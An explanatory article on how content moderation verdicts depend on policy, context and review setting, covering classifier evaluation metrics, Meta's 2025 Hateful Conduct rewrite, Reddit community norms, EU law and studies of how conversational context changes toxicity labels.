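# How content moderation decisions depend on policy and context, and how to evaluate moderation classifiers

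## What a moderation decision is and what it depends on

Content moderation is finding posts, images, messages and accounts that break the law or a platform's own rules, and deciding what to do about them. Social networks, marketplaces and companies that run AI chatbots all do it. The definition in the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, covers both automated and manual work. It includes demotion (showing a post to fewer people) and demonetisation as well as removal.

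The Act also requires online platforms to file a "statement of reasons" in a public database when they restrict something. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed about 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, about 21 million a day, from 367 active platforms. Fully automated decisions made up 43%. Many of the restrictions have little to do with speech, since two of the three most common categories of violation are prohibited or unsafe products and faulty consumer information.

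At that volume, software has to make many of the judgments. A moderation classifier is a model that takes a piece of content and returns a verdict or a score for whether it breaks a rule. Testing one involves having people mark the right answer for each post in a set and counting how often the classifier agrees. This is difficult because the right answer depends on more than the post itself. One site can be right to remove a post that another is right to leave up, and even on a single site the answer can change with the conversation around the post or with what the reviewer can see.

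### What moderators decide and where classifiers come in

Deletion is one option among many. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, which sets out the form platforms fill in for the database, lists removal, disabling access, demotion, age restriction, limits on interaction and labelling, with separate entries for stopping payments and suspending accounts. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sorts its measures into "remove, reduce and inform". Moderators can also leave a post up, or escalate it to someone with more time or authority. Neither outcome appears in the European database, because a statement must name at least one restriction, so nobody can work out from those 3.8 billion records how many violations the platforms missed.

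Each of these outcomes involves a verdict on whether the content breaks a rule and a choice of action if it does. Bluesky, a social network that moderates by attaching labels, uses different labels for verdicts and actions. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) distinguishes harm labels such as "intolerant", "rude" and "porn", which name a problem, from action labels such as "takedown", "warn" and "hide", which name a response. Meta's software also separates the two. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers.

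Classifiers can screen everything as it arrives, act alone when the case looks clear, or select content for human review. Large platforms often do these in sequence. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a small classifier of that name, describes pipelines that sort content by the classifier's confidence or by severity, with automatic action at one end and escalation to humans at the other. Meta's *How technology detects violations* explains that most removals on Facebook and Instagram happen automatically, often before anyone has seen the post.

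The same kind of tool also checks users' messages to AI systems and the systems' responses. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes a free classifier that returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm. OpenAI recommends using the flag for a first-pass decision and the scores for tasks such as routing and review queues, and it warns against blocking content automatically based on a score. The classifier can flag a chatbot's refusal just because it mentions the harm the chatbot is refusing to help with.

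Language models have already replaced roughly half of Meta's human review requests, and the company plans to push that share above 90% for some content types, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times. Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether this has improved decisions. Employees told the Guardian that the new systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. According to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more actual violations. Both claims could be true, since average performance can improve while performance in some languages gets worse. The count of mistakes also depends on which decisions are treated as correct. Meta's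 *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) uses the decisions of the company's most experienced reviewers for comparison, so "13% fewer mistakes" presumably means 13% fewer disagreements with those reviewers.

### The four inputs

It helps to write the verdict as a function:

*y* = *f*(content, context, policy, review setting)

Here *y* is the verdict: violation, no violation or, where the process allows it, escalate.

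Content is the post itself, and small changes to it can matter a lot. Meta gives the example of two nearly identical images of a health headline, one misleading and the other made accurate by changing two words. A person can easily see the difference, but software that matches images against known violations may miss it.

Context means the facts outside the content that bear on the decision, such as the preceding messages, the speaker, the audience and the purpose. The policy is the written rules, with their definitions and exceptions. Decisions often depend on the exceptions. For example, *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge images together with text, represents policies as networks of small rules in which one rule can override another or shift the point at which it applies.

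The review setting covers who or what decides, what they are shown, what question they have to answer, and how much time and discretion they have. Chakrabarti and colleagues (two of whom run Zentropi, a company that builds moderation tools) write that frontline reviewers on large platforms are mostly not allowed to use discretion, so platforms write policies for them as black-and-white codes, with instructions on when to escalate. Meta's current changeover deliberately alters the review setting. The company says it is changing only its method of enforcement, not its Community Standards, but some verdicts may still change.

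The usual benchmark has a shorter formula:

*y* = *f*(content)

Each post comes with one label, "hate speech" or "not hate speech", and the classifier has to reproduce it. This is harmless as long as the other three inputs stay fixed and everyone knows what they were, but outsiders often don't. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that most public benchmarks do not disclose the guidelines their labellers followed, or disclose something as minimal as an instruction to label hate speech. They argue for "policy-conditioned ground truth", in which the correct label depends on both the post and the policy. The same reasoning applies to the other two inputs, so a reference label, the verdict that a test treats as correct, holds only for a stated policy, context and review setting.

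The short formula limits accuracy by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose a test includes every post twice, once with the correct label under policy A and once with the correct label under policy B, and the two policies assign different labels to a share *d* of the posts. A classifier that receives only the post gives the same answer both times, so it is right once and wrong once on each post where the labels differ. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − *d*/2. If the labels differ on 20% of posts, the maximum is 90%, and more training data cannot raise it because the missing information is in the policy.

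### One post, two policies, two views

A user posts, "He called me a [slur] on the bus today." One platform bans every use of slurs, and another bans them only when the writer uses them to attack someone. On each platform, the reviewer sees either the whole post or only the slur, which a filter picked out.

| Policy | What the reviewer sees | Verdict | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
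| Bans every slur | Whole post | Violation | Starting point |
| Bans every slur | Slur only | Violation | Nothing: this rule needs only the word |
| Bans slurs used to attack | Whole post | No violation | The policy |
| Bans slurs used to attack | Slur only | Undetermined: escalate, or guess | The review setting |

How much of the post the reviewer sees can change the decision under the narrower rule, but not under the total ban, which prohibits the word in any context. A reviewer who sees the whole post can tell that the writer is reporting an attack on themselves, but one who sees only the slur cannot. The outcome then depends on which options the reviewer has. They can escalate the case if the system allows it, but if they must answer yes or no, they will probably say that the post breaks the rule, since a slur with nothing around it looks like an insult. That decision would be wrong,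 but retraining the reviewer would not fix it, because they made no mistake given what they could see.

Context can also reverse the decision. Suppose the man from the bus finds the post and pastes the sentence underneath to mock the person who wrote it. The words and the attack-only policy are the same, but the slur is now part of an attack.

Changes in how reviewers work can alter moderation statistics. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated share of Instagram views that showed forbidden nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changed review workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples, but it gives no breakdown that would rule out some real increase. If Meta is right, a figure that appears to measure what people post rose by about half because reviewers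 labelled the samples differently.

### Why two verdicts on the same post can differ

Two moderators, or a moderator and a classifier, may reach different decisions about the bus post for any of three different reasons.

Two reviewers who disagree about the same post may be applying different policies. If one platform is stricter, its reviewer can correctly call the post a violation while the other platform's reviewer correctly calls it no violation. People can argue about which policy is wiser, but a test that marks either reviewer wrong is measuring agreement with the policy chosen for the test.

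Two reviewers may also disagree because one of them has misapplied a policy they share. For example, a reviewer who has read the whole post makes a mistake by labeling a slur a violation when it isn't used as an attack and the policy bans only attacks. People make this mistake when they are tired or rushed, and classifiers make it because slurs appeared mostly in attacks in their training data. Meta allows for such mistakes when it labels samples for its statistics. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that two people may review a sample, with a third to break ties.

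Finally, the policy may not settle the case. Suppose the rule is "no hateful language". One reader thinks the post breaks it because the post contains a slur. Another thinks it doesn't because the writer is complaining about hateful language. Both readings are fair, and reading more carefully won't resolve the disagreement. A third reviewer can break the tie, but the label then records the majority's view, and a classifier that gives a different answer has not misapplied the rule.

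Chakrabarti and colleagues call a policy deterministic to the degree that independent readers reach the same verdicts from it, and they set the threshold at an agreement score of 0.9 out of 1. Readers can apply a ban on calls for violence by consulting the text if it defines violence and lists the groups, but a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" leaves too much to their own sense of what is offensive. To find weak spots in each draft policy, they had a language model reword it without changing its meaning, labelled the same posts under both wordings with an automated tool, and read the cases where the labels differed. They revised the policy and repeated the process until agreement between the two sets of labels was above 0.9.

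This is a good way to catch sloppy wording, but it has one weakness. The same tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, produces both sets of labels before people correct the mismatches. If it interprets an ambiguous phrase the same way every time, the labels will match and the ambiguity will go undetected, even though human readers would disagree about what the phrase means.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, working from the same complete Bluesky policy. The models usually chose the same label. When one chose "rude" and the other "safe", human annotators agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of cases. They agreed in 60% of cases on which model had found better support in the policy for its decision. Because the models had already disagreed on these posts, the 40% figure is weak evidence about agreement on ordinary posts. Low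 agreement can also come from careless annotators. A practical check is to ask each side which sentence of the policy it relied on. If both can point to one that fits, the policy needs rewriting.

### Counting a classifier's errors

Once the policy, context and review setting are fixed, the standard measures make sense. Imagine 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the policy. A classifier flags 104 posts, and 93 of those are violations. The other 11 are false positives, harmless posts that it flagged. The 7 violations it let through are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 93 out of 104, or 89%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, here 93 out of 100, or 93%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

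F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It comes to 91%. The counts are fictional, but the three percentages are those Chakrabarti and colleagues report for their classifier on their own hate-speech test.

All of these numbers change if the policy changes. The same classifier flag on the bus post is a true positive under the total ban and a false positive under the attack-only rule.

F1 also doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. On Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset, CoPE and OpenAI's GPT-4o both reached an F1 of 84%. GPT-4o had 91% precision and 78% recall, so 9% of its flags were wrong and it missed 22% of the violations. For CoPE, one in five flags was wrong and it missed 12% of the violations. A platform that deletes flagged content automatically might well prefer GPT-4o, while one that sends every flag to a human reviewer might well prefer CoPE.

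Many classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score leads to a flag or an action. OpenAI's guide shows a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence, so a threshold of 0.8 would flag it and a threshold of 0.9 would not. Raising the threshold makes a system less strict, which normally means fewer false positives and more false negatives. But changing the threshold can't create an exception for films, because OpenAI defines the category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which a war film does. Classifiers whose categories were set in training have this limit, while others take the platform's own policy as input along with the post. Thresholds can also become outdated, because OpenAI keeps upgrading the underlying model and tells developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibrating.

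Prevalence is the share of all content that breaks the policy in question. In the imaginary set it is 10%, far higher than on most platforms. The rarer violations are, the larger the share of a classifier's flags that are false. Meta measures prevalence by views, so a violating post seen a million times counts a million times as much as one seen once. Meta estimated that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025, or 15 to 16 views in every 10,000.

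The meaning of an error rate depends on its denominator. Under the heading "enforcement precision", Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This figure divides wrongful removals by everything posted, whereas precision in the sense above divides correct removals by all removals. Meta's figure allows for up to 100 million wrongful removals per 100 billion posts, and readers cannot tell from it whether one removal in a hundred was wrong or one in three.

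## How different written policies lead to different decisions on the same content

According to *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), platform policies on hate list the groups they protect, the kinds of attack they forbid and the exceptions they make, so that reviewers can enforce them consistently. Adding or removing an item can change whether a post violates the policy.

*Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* (Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues at LinkedIn, 2023) treats a policy as a set of separate themes plus a logical rule for combining them. Its sample spam policy bans any post that violates at least one theme, such as selling human organs or promoting cannabis. When the policy is updated to drop cryptocurrency and add pharmaceuticals, an advert for a crypto investment becomes acceptable and one for diet supplements becomes spam.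 Classifiers that learned the old policy from labelled examples perform poorly after updates like this. In a simulated update, ordinary classifiers found only 11% of the spam on average, compared with 41% when they had trained on every theme. Both figures were measured at a threshold where 95% of flags were correct.

### The parts of a policy that can reverse a verdict

Policies differ first in how they define the harm. "You are of no use to this world" is hateful, but Mullick and colleagues label it as not hate speech because it attacks no inherent trait such as race or sex. A rule against insults would prohibit it. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, covers attacks on people but generally not on concepts or institutions. "Muslims are stupid" therefore breaks the policy and "Islam is stupid" normally doesn't, while a rule against insulting religions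 would prohibit both.

Definitions can also depend on how much of a group a statement covers. Meta's ban on the most severe attacks does not apply to statements about less than half of a group, so it matters whether a post accuses immigrants in general or only some of them. In 2025 the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts, disagreed about this in the case of a German post about immigrants and gang rape. The Board overturned Meta's decision, but a minority thought the post did not accuse all or most immigrants.

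The list of protected groups matters just as much. *Scope Creep* (Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou, 2023) reviewed the hate speech rules of eight platforms and found that some protect veterans. "Veterans are parasites" breaks such a rule but not Meta's, which doesn't list veterans. Researchers' definitions vary too. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) collects many of them, including one that covers hateful comments about political opinion and social status, which most of the others leave out. "Conservatives are vermin" is hate speech under that definition but not under Meta's.

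A policy can also give a group partial protection. Meta protects migrants only against its first tier of attacks, which includes comparisons to insects. It therefore removes "Immigrants are cockroaches" but allows "Immigrants are stupid", which is a second-tier insult. It removes "Mexicans are stupid" because national origin has full protection.

A post can meet every part of a policy's definition of a violation and still stay up because of an exception. Meta's newsworthiness allowance lets it keep some rule-breaking posts that matter to public debate. The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) concerns two posts that misgendered a transgender woman and a teenage transgender athlete. Meta told the Board that it would have used the allowance to keep both up even if they had broken its rules, but only after escalation. In that case, a frontline reviewer who removed the posts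 and a specialist who restored them would both have been following the policy. Meta also has a satire exception for art, which applies only if the post mocks or criticises the offending element.

Nudity rules need exceptions for education and medicine because an image that would otherwise break the rules may be part of a lesson. Anatomy videos are one example, and companies make mistakes with them. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists a 2026 case, "Vulva Anatomy Educational Video," in which Meta changed its original decision after the Board took up the appeal.

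An exception can also apply to one of a company's products but not another. Meta lets people quote a slur to condemn it, but its *Hateful Conduct* page for advertisers bans slurs in any context. A museum could publish a post about the history of a slur but be unable to pay to promote it.

Many exceptions depend on why someone posted, so a policy needs a default for when the reason is unclear. For example, a post might contain only a racist slogan in quotation marks. Meta allows quotation where the speaker's intention is clear, but "may remove" the post where it isn't. The Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'* reports that Paolo Carozza, a member of the Oversight Board, described the opposite default for words with several meanings, which is to "presume in favor of a good and reasonable use". Moderators will sometimes remove a clumsy condemnation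 under Meta's default and leave up a deliberately vague attack under Carozza's.

Some rules apply only if the targeted person reports the post. Meta's bullying policy, for example, forbids misgendering a private adult only under that condition. Nine users reported the video in which a woman confronted a transgender woman in a university bathroom. The transgender woman was not one of them, so Meta found no violation. It told the Board that a report from her would have changed the decision. A classifier given only the video and caption could not apply this rule correctly, because neither shows who reported the post.

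The last part is the set of penalties. Meta's *Facebook Community Standards* separate content that is not allowed from content that stays up behind a warning screen or is open only to adults. A platform with warning screens can put one over a photograph of a war casualty, while a platform without them has to either remove the photograph or show it to everyone. Two platforms can therefore agree on how disturbing a picture is and still treat it differently.

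### Meta's January 2025 rewrite

On January 7, 2025, Meta renamed its Hate Speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and rewrote much of it. The protected characteristics stayed the same, while the lists of attacks and exceptions changed a good deal. Because Meta publishes earlier versions, anyone can apply both texts to the same statement:

| Statement | Old text | New text | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
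| "[Nationality] are cockroaches" | Violation | Violation | Nothing |
| "Gay people are mentally ill" | Violation | No violation | New exemption for claims of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation |
| "Transgender people don't exist" | Violation | No specific rule | Meta deleted the ban on denying that a group exists |
| "Women are property" | Violation | No specific rule | Meta deleted the ban on comparing women to objects |
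| "Keep trans women out of women's restrooms" | Violation | No violation | Wider exception for single-sex spaces |
| "I hate [nationality]" | Violation | Unclear | Meta deleted the example but kept the general ban on contempt |

The last row shows a drafting problem. The old policy listed "I hate" among its examples of forbidden contempt. The new list of forbidden content omits it, but the introduction above the list still says Meta removes "expressions of contempt or disgust". Two careful reviewers could therefore reach opposite decisions and each cite a sentence in support.

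Most of the changes loosened the rules, but Meta also added arguments for incarcerating a protected group to its definition of political exclusion. The old text required people to make their intentions clear when they quoted slurs or cursed at a gender after a break-up. The new text keeps this requirement only for quoting slurs.

Meta's published rules also left out part of its policy. According to the Oversight Board, Meta's internal guidance already let reviewers leave up calls to exclude people from sports based on gender, an exception missing from the public rule. Calls to exclude people from bathrooms could stay up only if a reviewer escalated them. The January 2025 rewrite made both exceptions public and told all reviewers to apply the one for bathrooms. Before that, an outsider grading Meta's decisions on sports against its public rules would have marked correct decisions as mistakes.

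The Board judged the two posts under both the old and new rules. All members found that neither post broke the new rules. Under the old rules, a majority found no violation, while a minority thought both posts should have been removed. They disagreed about captions that described the transgender woman as a student "who thinks he's a girl" and the athlete in similar words. The minority read this as denying that transgender people exist, but the majority thought the old rule required a more categorical statement. The members therefore disagreed about whether the new rules changed the outcome for these posts, which shows that it can be hard to tell how many decisions a policy change affects, even when both texts are available.

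### How rules differ between platforms and over time

Platforms agree more about some harms than others. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Social Media Platforms' Community Standards Address Influence Operations* (2021) found that nearly every platform banned spam and most had explicit rules on terrorism, while rules on false information and hate speech varied more. *HatePRISM* (2025) surveyed 14 platforms and judged that Telegram, WhatsApp, TikTok and Gab had no strict definition of hate speech.

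Platforms' hate speech rules mostly expanded for a long time. Mchangama and colleagues found that the average number of protected characteristics had more than doubled since 2010, and that bans on promoting hatred had expanded to cover stereotypes, conspiracy theories and curses. Their paper's title makes their view of this growth clear, and they work for a project that campaigns for free speech, but the count doesn't depend on their opinion. They suspect that pressure from governments and advertisers drove the growth, but they did not test that. Reddit's rules also expanded. Its chief executive described its rule on hate as "implicit" until June 2020, when Reddit published an explicit rule with a list of vulnerable groups, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Comparing Platform Hate Speech Policies*. Meta's rewrite, by contrast, narrowed its rules.

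Simon Karg's site *Would it stay up?* shows how decisions on the same statement vary with the policy applied. Karg collected nine platforms' hate speech rules since 2022, keeping only the 29 versions that changed what a rule prohibits or allows. CoPE, a classifier built by Chakrabarti and colleagues, judges each statement under every version. The test statements include derogatory claims about migrants, gay people, men and others, as well as criticisms of policies or ideas that Karg intended to be allowed. The rules of X, TikTok, LinkedIn and Truth Social include lighter outcomes than removal, so for those four CoPE judges each outcome separately and the site shows the most severe one that applies. Truth Social has no rule on hate, so its full guidelines are used instead.

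The results are a model's reading of written rules. They do not show what any platform removes, as Karg says prominently on the page.

The design is still useful, because the statement stays fixed while the rule varies. But a model can react to wording that makes no difference to a human reader, so Karg goes a little too far in concluding that when the verdict changes between versions, "the rule change made the difference". Karg's own list of known errors shows the problem. CoPE removed a criticism of a religion's teaching under Snapchat's 2022 rule, and a criticism of immigration policy under three Snapchat versions and TikTok's 2023 rule. Its confidence was as high as 79%, and the site marks verdicts as borderline only below 65%.

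These may not all be errors. Snapchat's rule forbids content that demeans or defames on the basis of religion or immigration status, and a person reading it literally might also apply it to a harsh attack on a religion's teaching. If so, the rule doesn't settle the case, and the "known answer" is what the statement's writer intended.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) shows how far enforcement can differ from written policy. It labelled a sample of tweets from a single day and checked five months later which were still online. Twitter had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than others. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, and several that openly called for mass violence remained online.

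### Different norms on the same platform

Reddit has a site-wide content policy, and each of its communities, called subreddits, adds its own rules, which volunteer moderators enforce. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) inferred what is enforced in practice from 2.8 million comments that moderators removed from 100 large subreddits between May 2016 and March 2017.

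The researchers trained a separate classifier for each subreddit on comments its moderators had removed and an equal number they had left up. Each classifier then predicted whether its subreddit would have removed each of the 2.8 million comments. The researchers grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions, which produced six clusters and left four subreddits that matched no other. Software sorted the comments typical of each group into topics, and three people read samples and named the norm behind each topic.

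They identified 8 "macro" norms that hold across nearly all the subreddits, 21 "meso" norms that hold in some clusters, and 15 "micro" norms particular to single subreddits. They based the macro norms on comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would have removed, including racist and homophobic slurs, personal attacks and abuse of moderators. Some meso norms are more surprising. For example, a cluster that includes r/gifs and r/videos is likely to remove "Thank you so much for sharing this", apparently because it adds nothing for other readers. At the micro level, r/askscience removes explanations based on high-school science.

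These findings come from predictions, and the classifiers were mediocre, with a mean F1 of 71.4% on test sets where half the comments had been removed. When two classifiers give different predictions for a comment, the subreddits may have different norms or one classifier may be wrong. The three readers also saw comments without the surrounding conversation and could not name a norm for 32 of 100 topics. I would be especially careful with the claim that hostility towards Muslims and immigrants violates norms in only one small cluster. The method identified comments that a cluster removes unusually often compared with other subreddits, so it provides little evidence of what those other subreddits tolerate.

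Later work supports the general picture but doesn't test those counts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) reused the removed comments to estimate how common macro-norm violations are, so it is not an independent check. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) also found removal patterns particular to single subreddits. Some patterns in r/fantasyfootball seemed to match a written rule against threads about one user's own team, but the match is a guess because the data didn't show which thread a comment came from. *ValueScope* (2024) studied community approval and found that subreddits on different topics reward the same tone to different degrees. The original study covered only English. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) began to fill that gap with German, French and Spanish subreddits, although it worked from written rules.

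Most of the norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found did not appear in subreddits' published rules, and they cite a survey in which about half of all subreddits had no published rules. A classifier that receives only the published policy therefore has no information about norms such as the one against thank-you notes in r/gifs.

### Illegal content and content that breaks the terms

National law adds another set of rules. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany, while in the United States the First Amendment generally protects it. Meta bans it everywhere as a harmful stereotype, so it has two grounds for removing such a post in Germany and one in the United States. A platform with no rule of its own would have a reason to block the post for German users but not for Americans.

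The EU's Digital Services Act leaves most of these differences in place. It defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or the law of any member state (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*). According to a study published by Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, EU law itself outlaws four types of content: child sexual abuse material, racist and xenophobic hate speech, terrorist content and infringements of intellectual property. What else is illegal varies widely between member states.

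The Act also distinguishes illegal content from content that breaches a platform's own terms. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post on either ground must give the user a clear and specific explanation. Article 14 requires platforms to publish their restrictions in plain language and to apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately. Platforms may still ban lawful speech. *New content moderation rules in Germany* (Hembt) explains that Germany's Federal Supreme Court has confirmed this for posts that fall short of a crime, provided that users get procedural safeguards. In the United States, platforms have a constitutional argument for the same freedom. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in its feeds as the platform's own expression. Tourkochoriti (2026) examines this case, among others, in comparing American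 and European regulation.

A platform whose terms are broader than the law can often remove a post without deciding whether it is illegal. This makes its moderation decisions poor training data for a classifier meant to detect illegal content. A removal shows only that the post broke the terms, and the platform may not have checked the posts it left up against the law of the country where people saw them.

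### One standard or many

People who want a common standard argue that it would make moderation more predictable and treat users more equally. Someone who uses five sites can't be expected to study five policies, and it seems unfair for one person to lose an account over a joke that another person can post without penalty. Meta applies one set of policies to Facebook users worldwide. Mchangama and colleagues would go further and base every platform's hate speech rules on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects free expression and requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Most of the platforms they studied have already committed to respecting human rights standards.

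People applying the same text can still reach different decisions. When the Oversight Board applied this treaty to the two posts about transgender people, the majority saw no likely or imminent incitement, while the minority saw an imminent risk of discrimination and violence that required removal. The Board's test for incitement includes the speaker's status, the political situation and the likelihood of harm. A reviewer with a few seconds per post can hardly assess these factors, so a common standard would have to be much cruder for reviewers to apply it predictably.

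One argument for letting communities set different standards is that they serve different purposes and audiences. r/AskHistorians removes jokes because its readers come for answers, but the same rule would defeat the purpose of r/funny. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of Reddit moderators, warns that uniform standards risk undercutting this diversity. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe says that global rules can also harm marginalised groups. Another argument is for self-government, because members of a community know its customs better than a distant policy team does.

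But self-government also lets local rule-makers silence their critics. Nearly every subreddit in the 2018 study enforced the same eight norms, one of which was a ban on abusing and criticising moderators. Where the rules are unwritten, users may not find out about such a ban until they are silenced under it. How much this matters depends on how easily people can leave. Someone who dislikes one football subreddit can start another, but leaving the platform that all their relatives use is much harder.

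The two positions are compatible if the common standard is a minimum. Reddit already works this way, with a site-wide policy that applies to every community and local rules added on top. Communities left to write their own rules also often converge on the basics. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) traces subreddit rules from 2011 to 2023, and its largest group consists of 634 communities that adopted a basic civility rule early and rarely departed from it. Mchangama and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for other platforms, in which users choose among third-party filters, all of which must respect human rights law. This seems the most promising option, but deciding what the minimum includes is hard. It is easy to agree that it should rule out spam and violent threats, but harder to agree on whether it should rule out "Immigrants are stupid", which no community could then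 allow.

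## How conversation, speaker and purpose change a decision

A single policy can require opposite decisions about the same words, because many rules depend on facts outside the text. Whether a slur is an attack depends on who is using it and why. Whether a message is a threat can depend on what the sender wrote earlier in the conversation.

### The conversation around a post

"See you at the school gates" is an ordinary message between two parents, but it is a threat if the sender's previous message was "Report me again and I'll go after your kids". A moderator who sees only the message about the school gates has no reason to remove it.

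Earlier messages can also make a post harmless. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) give the example of "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile but answers a question about the title of a film. Earlier messages can reveal irony too. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) found the reply "Great argument!", which reads as praise on its own but is probably sarcastic because it follows a comment that called another user "inherently stupid".

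An emoji means so little alone that the decision to remove it can depend entirely on what it responds to. A monkey emoji is fine under a zoo video. But in February 2026, the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have removed monkey emojis aimed at Black people in two cases, according to CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism.

### Labelling the same posts with and without context

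Researchers have measured how often the conversation changes a label by having people label the same posts first without the preceding messages and then with them. The labelers had little policy to apply. They judged whether a post was "toxic", which Pavlopoulos and colleagues define as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues took 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers saw only the comment, and another also saw the discussion title and the previous comment. Nobody was in both groups, so the workers who rated a comment without its context hadn't already seen that context. Three people in each group rated each comment, and the researchers rounded the average to toxic or not toxic. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labeled toxic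 only with context and 4 only without it, so the number of comments labeled toxic was 16 with context and 11 without.

A nine-to-four split is weak evidence of a direction, since 13 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time. The same paper has better evidence from a larger set of 20,000 random comments. Workers who saw the context called 1.5% of their 10,000 comments toxic, while workers who labelled the other 10,000 without context called 0.6% toxic.

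Xenos and colleagues tested how context changes toxicity ratings, using 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from news sites. Ten people rated each post without context, and five different people rated it with the previous post in view. Each post's score was the share of raters who called it toxic. Showing the context lowered the score for 24.3% of posts and raised it for 9.6%. The score of one post, which accused its reader of "innate bigotry and racism", was 70% without context and 0% among raters who could see that it was replying to a complaint about immigrants. When the researchers converted the scores to yes-or-no labels, 5.3% of posts had a different label with context than without it.

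Part of the imbalance in the scores would appear even if context had no effect, because ten raters are more likely than five to include at least one who objects to a harmless post. If every rater had a 2% chance of objecting, replacing ten raters with five would lower the score for about 17% of posts and raise it for about 9%. Xenos and colleagues also describe their result as consistent with the 2020 study, which shares four authors with theirs, but that study found more toxicity when raters saw the context.

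The third study, *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021), reanalysed more than 8,000 tweets for which Menini and colleagues had collected labels. The same group of annotators labelled the tweets twice, three months apart, and the second time they also saw between one and five earlier tweets. The majority label changed for 12% of the tweets, and 81% of those changes were from toxic to non-toxic.

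One author then read all 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed and judged the reason for each. Context had been necessary in 55% of cases. In another 31%, the annotators had made a mistake in one of the rounds, and 14% were too unclear to decide. If those judgments are right, context changed the correct answer for about 6.6% of the tweets, which is close to the 5% in the other two studies.

| Study | Posts | Context shown | Who labelled | Labels that changed | Main direction |
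|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | Previous comment and title | Two separate groups | 5.2% | To toxic |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news-site comments | Previous comment | Ten people without context, five others with it | 5.3% | To non-toxic |
| Anuchitanukul and colleagues | Over 8,000 tweets | One to five tweets | The same group twice | 12% | To non-toxic |

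### Why the studies disagree about direction

The Twitter sample had a much larger share of posts that looked toxic without context than the Wikipedia sample. On Wikipedia, only 11 of the 250 comments looked toxic without context. Adding context changed 4 of those 11 (36%) to harmless and 9 of the other 239 (4%) to toxic. Among the tweets, context roughly halved the number that counted as toxic, which together with the changes above implies that about 15% looked toxic at first. Context changed about two-thirds of those to harmless and about 3% of the rest to toxic. In both samples, context was far more likely to change the label of a post that looked toxic than of one that looked harmless.

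Eleven comments are too few to compare the two clearance rates closely, but there are reasons to expect a higher rate on Twitter. Anuchitanukul and colleagues examined 250 of the changed labels and found that in 69% of the changes from toxic to non-toxic, the earlier tweets were neutral. The relabelled tweets tended to contain swear words used for emphasis. Without the earlier tweets, a reader may mistake a conversation between two friends about breakfast for a quarrel.

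The procedures differed too. Menini and colleagues showed annotators up to five tweets of context, while the Wikipedia study showed one comment. They found that longer context made annotators more likely to call a tweet harmless. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had tried showing more than one comment, but their workers then tended to ignore the context. To get workers to read the previous comment, the researchers asked whether it was more or less toxic than the one being labelled. That question may also have led workers to look for hostility, although nobody tested this.

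With separate groups of labellers, as in the Wikipedia study, some label changes reflect differences between people. Using the same people twice avoids that, but people change their minds over three months. A second round of labelling without context would show how many labels change anyway, but that control is missing. Ordinary inconsistency should produce roughly as many changes in each direction, so it can't easily explain the 81% in the Twitter data, though it could explain a good part of the 5% in the Wikipedia data.

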